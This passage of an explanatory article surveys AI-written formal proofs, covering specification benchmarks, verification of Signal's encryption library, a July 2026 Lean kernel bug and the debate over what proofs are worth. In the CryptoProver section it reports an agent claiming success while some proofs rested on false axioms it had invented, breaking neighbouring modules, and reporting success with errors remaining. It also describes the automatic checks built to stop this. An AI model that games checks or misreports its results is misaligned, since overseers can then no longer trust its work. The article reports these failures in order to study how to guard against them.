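VERINA seems to have fewer errors. In an earlier experiment, in which provers received both the program and the specification, Sosso and colleagues found mistakes in 6 of VERINA's 189 entries. That method would have missed many weak specifications, so the true number is probably higher.

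### Writing specifications from prose

With simple instructions, Claude wrote a defensible specification for 147 of CLEVER's 161 descriptions. With more detailed guidance, it did so for 157, and the number of specifications with errors that Claude itself introduced fell from 10 to 2. Most of its mistakes were missing constraints, while the human authors had more often misused Lean's notation.

However, the agents could prove far fewer specifications equivalent to the reference. Claude proved 59 equivalent with simple instructions and 56 with guidance. Flawed references explain much of the gap, but on the 80 problems with sound references, Claude's two runs still produced 77 defensible specifications and only 61 proofs of equivalence.

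Even a proof of equivalence can be empty. CLEVER's theorem requires that any program f meets one specification on all inputs exactly when it meets the other:

for every f: (for all x, P(f, x)) ⇔ (for all x, Q(f, x)).

If no program can meet specification P or specification Q, both sides of the equivalence are false for every program f, so the theorem is true even if P and Q describe unrelated tasks. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Comparing P and Q separately for each input would make such equivalences much less likely.

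The remaining disagreements mostly come from ambiguous descriptions. Claude's specifications often differed from the references on how the program should handle unusual inputs, such as an empty list or a negative number. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to specify every reasonable reading of 105 descriptions, it produced 290 specifications, 15 of which matched a reference. One CLEVER problem is to check that a date has the form mm-dd-yyyy, but the description doesn't specify whether a single-digit month is acceptable. A model can prove a program correct under either reading, so the person who wants the program has to choose.

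## Proofs of deployed software: the Signal encryption library

Vericoding benchmarks consist mostly of short programs that nobody depends on. Signal, by contrast, is a messaging app with an estimated 218 million downloads, and in 2026 three projects worked on proofs about its encryption code. The projects cover different parts of the code and use different tools, but news reports have sometimes confused them.

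### Signal Shot

The Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, announced Signal Shot on 20 April 2026. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes it as a challenge to the community to verify Signal. The app's main encryption library, libsignal, is written in Rust. According to Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, the plan is to translate the Rust code into Lean with a tool called Aeneas and then prove it correct.

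Rust programs change values in place, while a function in a proof assistant only takes values and returns values. This Rust function adds 1 to a number stored elsewhere in the program:

```
fn bump(x: &mut u32) { *x = *x + 1; }
```

Aeneas turns it into a Lean function of roughly this form:

```
def bump (x : U32) : Result U32 := x + 1
```

The Lean version takes the old value and returns the new one. The translation is faithful because Rust prevents the rest of the program from reading or changing x while `bump` is using it. The type `Result` covers the case where the addition fails because x is already the largest 32-bit number.

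Aeneas handles only "safe" Rust, in which the compiler enforces these rules. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* notes that parts of Signal's code are unsafe and suggests additional tools for them, though the company sells this kind of work. Signal already had some proofs. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs that run automatically whenever engineers change the code, but these proofs cover only the core of one new component, which protects messages against future quantum computers.

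### A library proof for $467

An AI tool took half a day and less than $500 to produce a proof about curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve arithmetic that Signal uses. Inc. Russia reports the time and cost correctly but wrongly says that the tool verified the Signal protocol.

The tool is CryptoProver, which Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, built around a coding agent and the verifier Verus. People supplied contracts (preconditions and postconditions) for the library's public functions. A simplified contract for adding two numbers modulo a prime P is

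as_nat(field_add(a, b)) = (as_nat(a) + as_nat(b)) mod P,

where as_nat gives the number that a group of machine words represents. The agent had to write the intermediate specifications that connect such contracts to a fixed library of trusted facts, and then prove them. A bad intermediate specification couldn't weaken the final claim, because the public contracts stayed fixed and Verus had to prove them from whatever the agent wrote.

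In an early version, most of the rules against cheating were only instructions in the prompt. The agent reported success on 97.1% of the proof obligations, but an audit found 11 proofs that rested on axioms the agent had invented. Ten of the axioms were false. One effectively made any string of bytes the compressed form of any point on the curve. Five other proofs had broken neighbouring modules. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45.

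Sun and colleagues then enforced the rules with eight automatic checks. One rejects new axioms, and another rejects any attempt to read the human-written proof from the project's history. With these checks, Claude Fable 5 finished the library in 11.4 hours, at an API cost of $466.99. Without CryptoProver's checks, search tools and control program, the same model cost $1,117 and reported success although seven errors remained.

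The library's original developers reported that their own proof took three people five months. Sun and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 11.4 hours began only after people had written the contracts, supplied the trusted library and chosen the order of the proofs. The 11.4 hours also exclude the early runs, which cost $1,452 and from which the team learned which checks it needed.

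### AlphaProof Code

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, announced on 10 November 2026, comes much closer to proving the protocol. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the team verified a compiled copy of libsignal for AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of Arm processors. Agents running on the Gemini 4 Carbon model wrote the proofs in Lean.

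The agents first wrote a Lean model of the machine, which defines how instructions change registers and memory and how Linux processes and system calls behave. Take the instruction `EOR X0, X0, X1`. It compares the bits of registers X0 and X1 and writes a 1 to X0 wherever they differ, an operation called exclusive or (⊕). A model can describe it as a step from one machine state to the next:

X0′ = X0 ⊕ X1
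PC′ = PC + 4

Everything else stays the same. PC is the address of the next instruction, and each instruction occupies four bytes.

Next came the specifications of the cryptography. Researchers and models drafted them together, and human experts reviewed every one, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). For a toy cipher with message m and key k, the specification might be enc(m, k) = m ⊕ k. Some properties follow from the specification alone. Since k ⊕ k = 0,

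enc(enc(m, k), k) = m,

so encrypting twice with the same key recovers the message. For the real protocol, this mathematical layer came to just over 1.2 million lines of Lean.

The largest part of the work linked the processor's instructions to the specifications. If the toy cipher compiles to an exclusive or followed by a return, the claim is a Hoare triple:

{ X0 = m and X1 = k } EOR X0, X0, X1; RET { X0 = enc(m, k) }

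According to the machine model, X0 contains m ⊕ k after the first instruction, and the return does not change X0, so the triple is true. Together with the equation above, the triple proves that running the machine code twice with the same key recovers the message. For libsignal, this layer took 5.3 million lines.

The two layers total 6.5 million lines, which matches the figure in Libnanews' *Signal*. Agents then audited the work and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. If "codebase" means the Lean files, that is about 65,000 lines.

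### What DeepMind proved about Signal

The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. PQXDH lets two people establish a shared secret even if one of them is offline, and the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys during their conversation.

A simple ratchet computes each key from the previous one with a function H that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

k₂ = H(k₁), k₃ = H(k₂), and so on.

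Someone who steals k₃ can't work out k₂, so earlier messages stay secret. But the thief can compute k₄ and every later key. Signal therefore mixes in fresh secrets from new key exchanges to stop a thief who no longer has access to the device from computing the keys that follow. Libnanews lists confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain compromises among the properties that DeepMind proved.

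*Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*, in The Indian Express, reports that the project found no new vulnerabilities. Faulty code could also pass if the specifications were too weak, so the researchers tested them by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. The specifications are therefore strong enough to exclude those two bugs, but the researchers knew about both in advance, so the test gives less assurance about kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

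The researchers said they spent most of their effort on specifications rather than proofs, according to Tom's Hardware. Writing the specifications also became a "stress test for the literature", which suggests that published descriptions of the protocol were not always precise enough to formalise.

### Removing the compiler

Signal Shot's approach relies on two correct translations of the same Rust source code. Aeneas translates it into Lean for the proof, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions for the phone. If either translation is wrong, the Lean theorem can be true while the running program misbehaves.

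AlphaProof Code avoids both translations by starting from the instructions themselves. Suppose a faulty compiler produced `ORR`, which writes a 1 wherever at least one bit is 1, instead of `EOR` in the toy cipher. With m = 1 and k = 1, the result would be 1 instead of 0. Nobody could then prove the triple, whatever caused the compiler's error, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

Another solution is to prove the compiler correct once. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that its output behaves as the source program allows. The proof covers every program CompCert compiles, but libsignal's developers would need an equivalent compiler for Rust.

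The disadvantage of proving a binary is that the result applies only to that binary. A new release, a different compiler setting or a different kind of processor requires at least some new proof. ETV Bharat reports that the guarantee extends to "the exact code running on devices", which seems too strong because the team compiled libsignal for Linux on Arm with some extra code around it. An iPhone, for example, runs a different binary.

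### The trusted base

Lean can check all 6.5 million lines of proof, but not whether the theorems describe the real world. People have to trust the specifications and the machine description, which Libnanews puts at about 26,000 lines. That is only 0.4% of the total, but still a lot of technical text to get right. The table lists what must be correct for the proof to mean what it should.

| Part | Example of a possible failure |
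|---|---|
| Specification | it omits an attack that matters to users |
| Processor and Linux model | a real chip executes an instruction differently |
| Cryptographic assumptions | somebody breaks a component that the proof treats as secure |
| Lean's kernel | a bug lets a false proof through |
| Hardware | a memory fault changes a key, or corrupts the check of the proof |

DeepMind's proof relies on cryptographic assumptions because it represents low-level components by contracts. If curve arithmetic is among those components, as seems likely, Sun and colleagues' work could help to prove what is now assumed about it. Someone would first have to show that the two sets of contracts agree, since one proof is about Rust source in Verus and the other is about Arm instructions in Lean.

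A program can meet its specification and still leak secrets through timing. Suppose a program checks a secret 16-byte code one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. An attacker who can measure the delay can find each byte in at most 256 tries, or 4,096 tries in all, instead of up to 2¹²⁸. A version that always compares all 16 bytes returns the same answers, so both versions meet a specification that covers only the answers. Sun and colleagues state that their result does not cover timing or other side channels. The properties reported for AlphaProof Code don't include timing either, and the machine model, as Tom's Hardware describes it, covers registers, memory and system calls but not execution time.

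The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the app. Code elsewhere in Signal could copy a message before libsignal encrypts it, and every theorem about libsignal would still be true.

### How much labour the proofs took

AlphaProof Code's verification of Signal took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat. For earlier proofs, Tom's Hardware gives twenty years for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and six, the usual estimate, for CompCert. Both figures are in person-years, not calendar years. In their 2009 paper on seL4, Gerwin Klein, June Andronick and their colleagues put the proof at about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on the kernel proof itself and the rest on tools and libraries. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, so at 1,800 working hours a year, the kernel proof took more than two hours per line.

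DeepMind's figure is in calendar weeks, and the company hasn't disclosed the cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. Earlier verification work on Signal also helped. Even so, 50 people working full time for four weeks would be less than four person-years, so the saving in human labour is probably large.

Microsoft's work on SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, provides a clearer cost estimate. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how engineers turn a published standard into a formal specification, Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, and a proof shows that the translated code meets the specification. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that AI agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines, at an average cost of a few dollars per line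 of Rust. The proofs are longer than human ones, but only 14 exceed 500 lines. Son Ho, who developed Aeneas and works on SymCrypt, says in slides from Lean (2026) that the team is verifying code faster than it can write it.

The agents benefit when an earlier proof exists. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved CompCert from its original proof assistant to Lean in six weeks. That is impressive for so large a proof, though the agents were porting it rather than inventing it.

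A smaller project illustrates how much depends on the theorem. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved a property of the new version. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, says that nobody had expected this to be possible yet. The theorem, which de Moura quotes in full in a later talk, says that for any data smaller than one gibibyte and any compression level,

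decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

This theorem rules out lost or corrupted data for every such input. But two functions that copied their input unchanged would also satisfy it, because it doesn't require the output to be shorter or to follow the zlib format. The evidence for those two properties comes from the test suite that the Lean version passed. The proof doesn't apply to the original C library, which most software uses.

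### The Lean kernel error of July 2026

All the Lean proofs above depend on the kernel, which accepted an invalid proof in July 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the unproved claim that every Collatz sequence reaches 1. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`. Both Lean and a copy of nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean proofs, accepted it.

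The fault in Lean concerned inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their values. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Definitions can also be nested, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel has to check inductive definitions because some of them lead to contradictions. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the kernel skipped part of the type check for nested types with "phantom" parameters, which a definition names but doesn't use in its data. The kernel could therefore accept an ill-formed definition that allowed a proof of False, from which any other statement can be proved.

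Nanoda didn't have this fault, but it had an unrelated one, which someone else had reported independently and its developer had only recently fixed. Kumar's file exploited both faults, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda should have rejected it.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July, according to De Moura's postmortem of 1 August, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An hour later, Lean's developers published a fix that makes the kernel check the arguments it had skipped.

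Using several checkers still helps, but less against a deliberate attack than against random errors. If two checkers each missed one faulty proof in a thousand at random, both would miss the same one only once in a million. Kumar's file wasn't a random error, and someone who looks for a fault in each checker can exploit both in one proof. Each additional checker therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible. The checkers also have to be up to date. Comparator, the slower of the tools described earlier for checking AI-written proofs, accepted proofs that used this kernel bug. For important proofs, it therefore makes sense to run an external checker too, and to recheck old proofs after each kernel repair.

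A week earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1, but that bug didn't affect Comparator. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) later described a fault outside the kernel, in a function that extracts parts of strings, which made Lean display a nonsensical proof as correct. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

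None of this gives much reason to doubt the Signal proofs. Kumar built his file to exploit two known faults, and a proof is unlikely to exploit them by accident. The risk is greater when a model has strong incentives to get something past the checker, as in Sun and colleagues' early runs, where the model invented axioms.

### The dispute over what proofs are worth

Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, argues that a proof doesn't protect a system from hardware failures or users' mistakes. Inc. Russia reports that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more defects in the verified code. Wilson has a commercial interest in this argument, since Antithesis (2026) sells automated testing and has raised $105 million to develop it. His experience is still relevant because a test runs the whole system and can reveal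 problems the specification left out.

Andronick and Klein, who now run the verification company Proofcraft, have a different concern: if AI also writes the specifications, developers may get a false sense of security. Their objection is harder to dismiss as a sales argument because they sell verification themselves, although cheap automated proofs could also compete with their services. DeepMind's experience supports their concern, since its experts reviewed every specification and this took most of the effort.

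The companies building these tools reply that verification has become possible and urgent. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded the start-up &Truth, compares verification with AI's recent success on open mathematical problems. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws very quickly, so removing those flaws in advance is more valuable. Investors have backed this view with $70 million for &Truth and $295 million for Harmonic. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* reports that Axiom, the company behind AXLE, was valued at $1.6 billion with about 20 employees. Barrett and Sun, who worked on CryptoProver, are affiliated with &Truth, so the $467 result is also good publicity for their company.

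The best evidence on their side comes from a project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, although Anthropic too sells the model it used, Claude. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, Claude turned existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs, into formal specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries can't crash under stated conditions. The project also found hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed. One appeared only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a combination that random tests would rarely try.

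These proofs total about 180 million lines, but the property they establish is far weaker than those proved for Signal, because a program that never crashes can still leak every message. They cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simulated Linux environment. Wilson's tests and Anthropic's proofs each found bugs the other missed, so a developer who has the resources for both methods has good reason to use them.

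Verified code also has to change. Inc. Russia reports that Apple, which has verified its cryptographic library, is cautious about updating it because the audits take so long. Proofs that are easy to produce could remove much of that delay, and Claude produced new proofs for updated programs in the Anthropic project. Sun and colleagues consider it an open question whether people will be able to maintain AI-written proofs as a library changes. If agents can write new proofs for each release, maintaining the old ones may not matter much, but somebody will still have to decide whether the old specification fits the new code.
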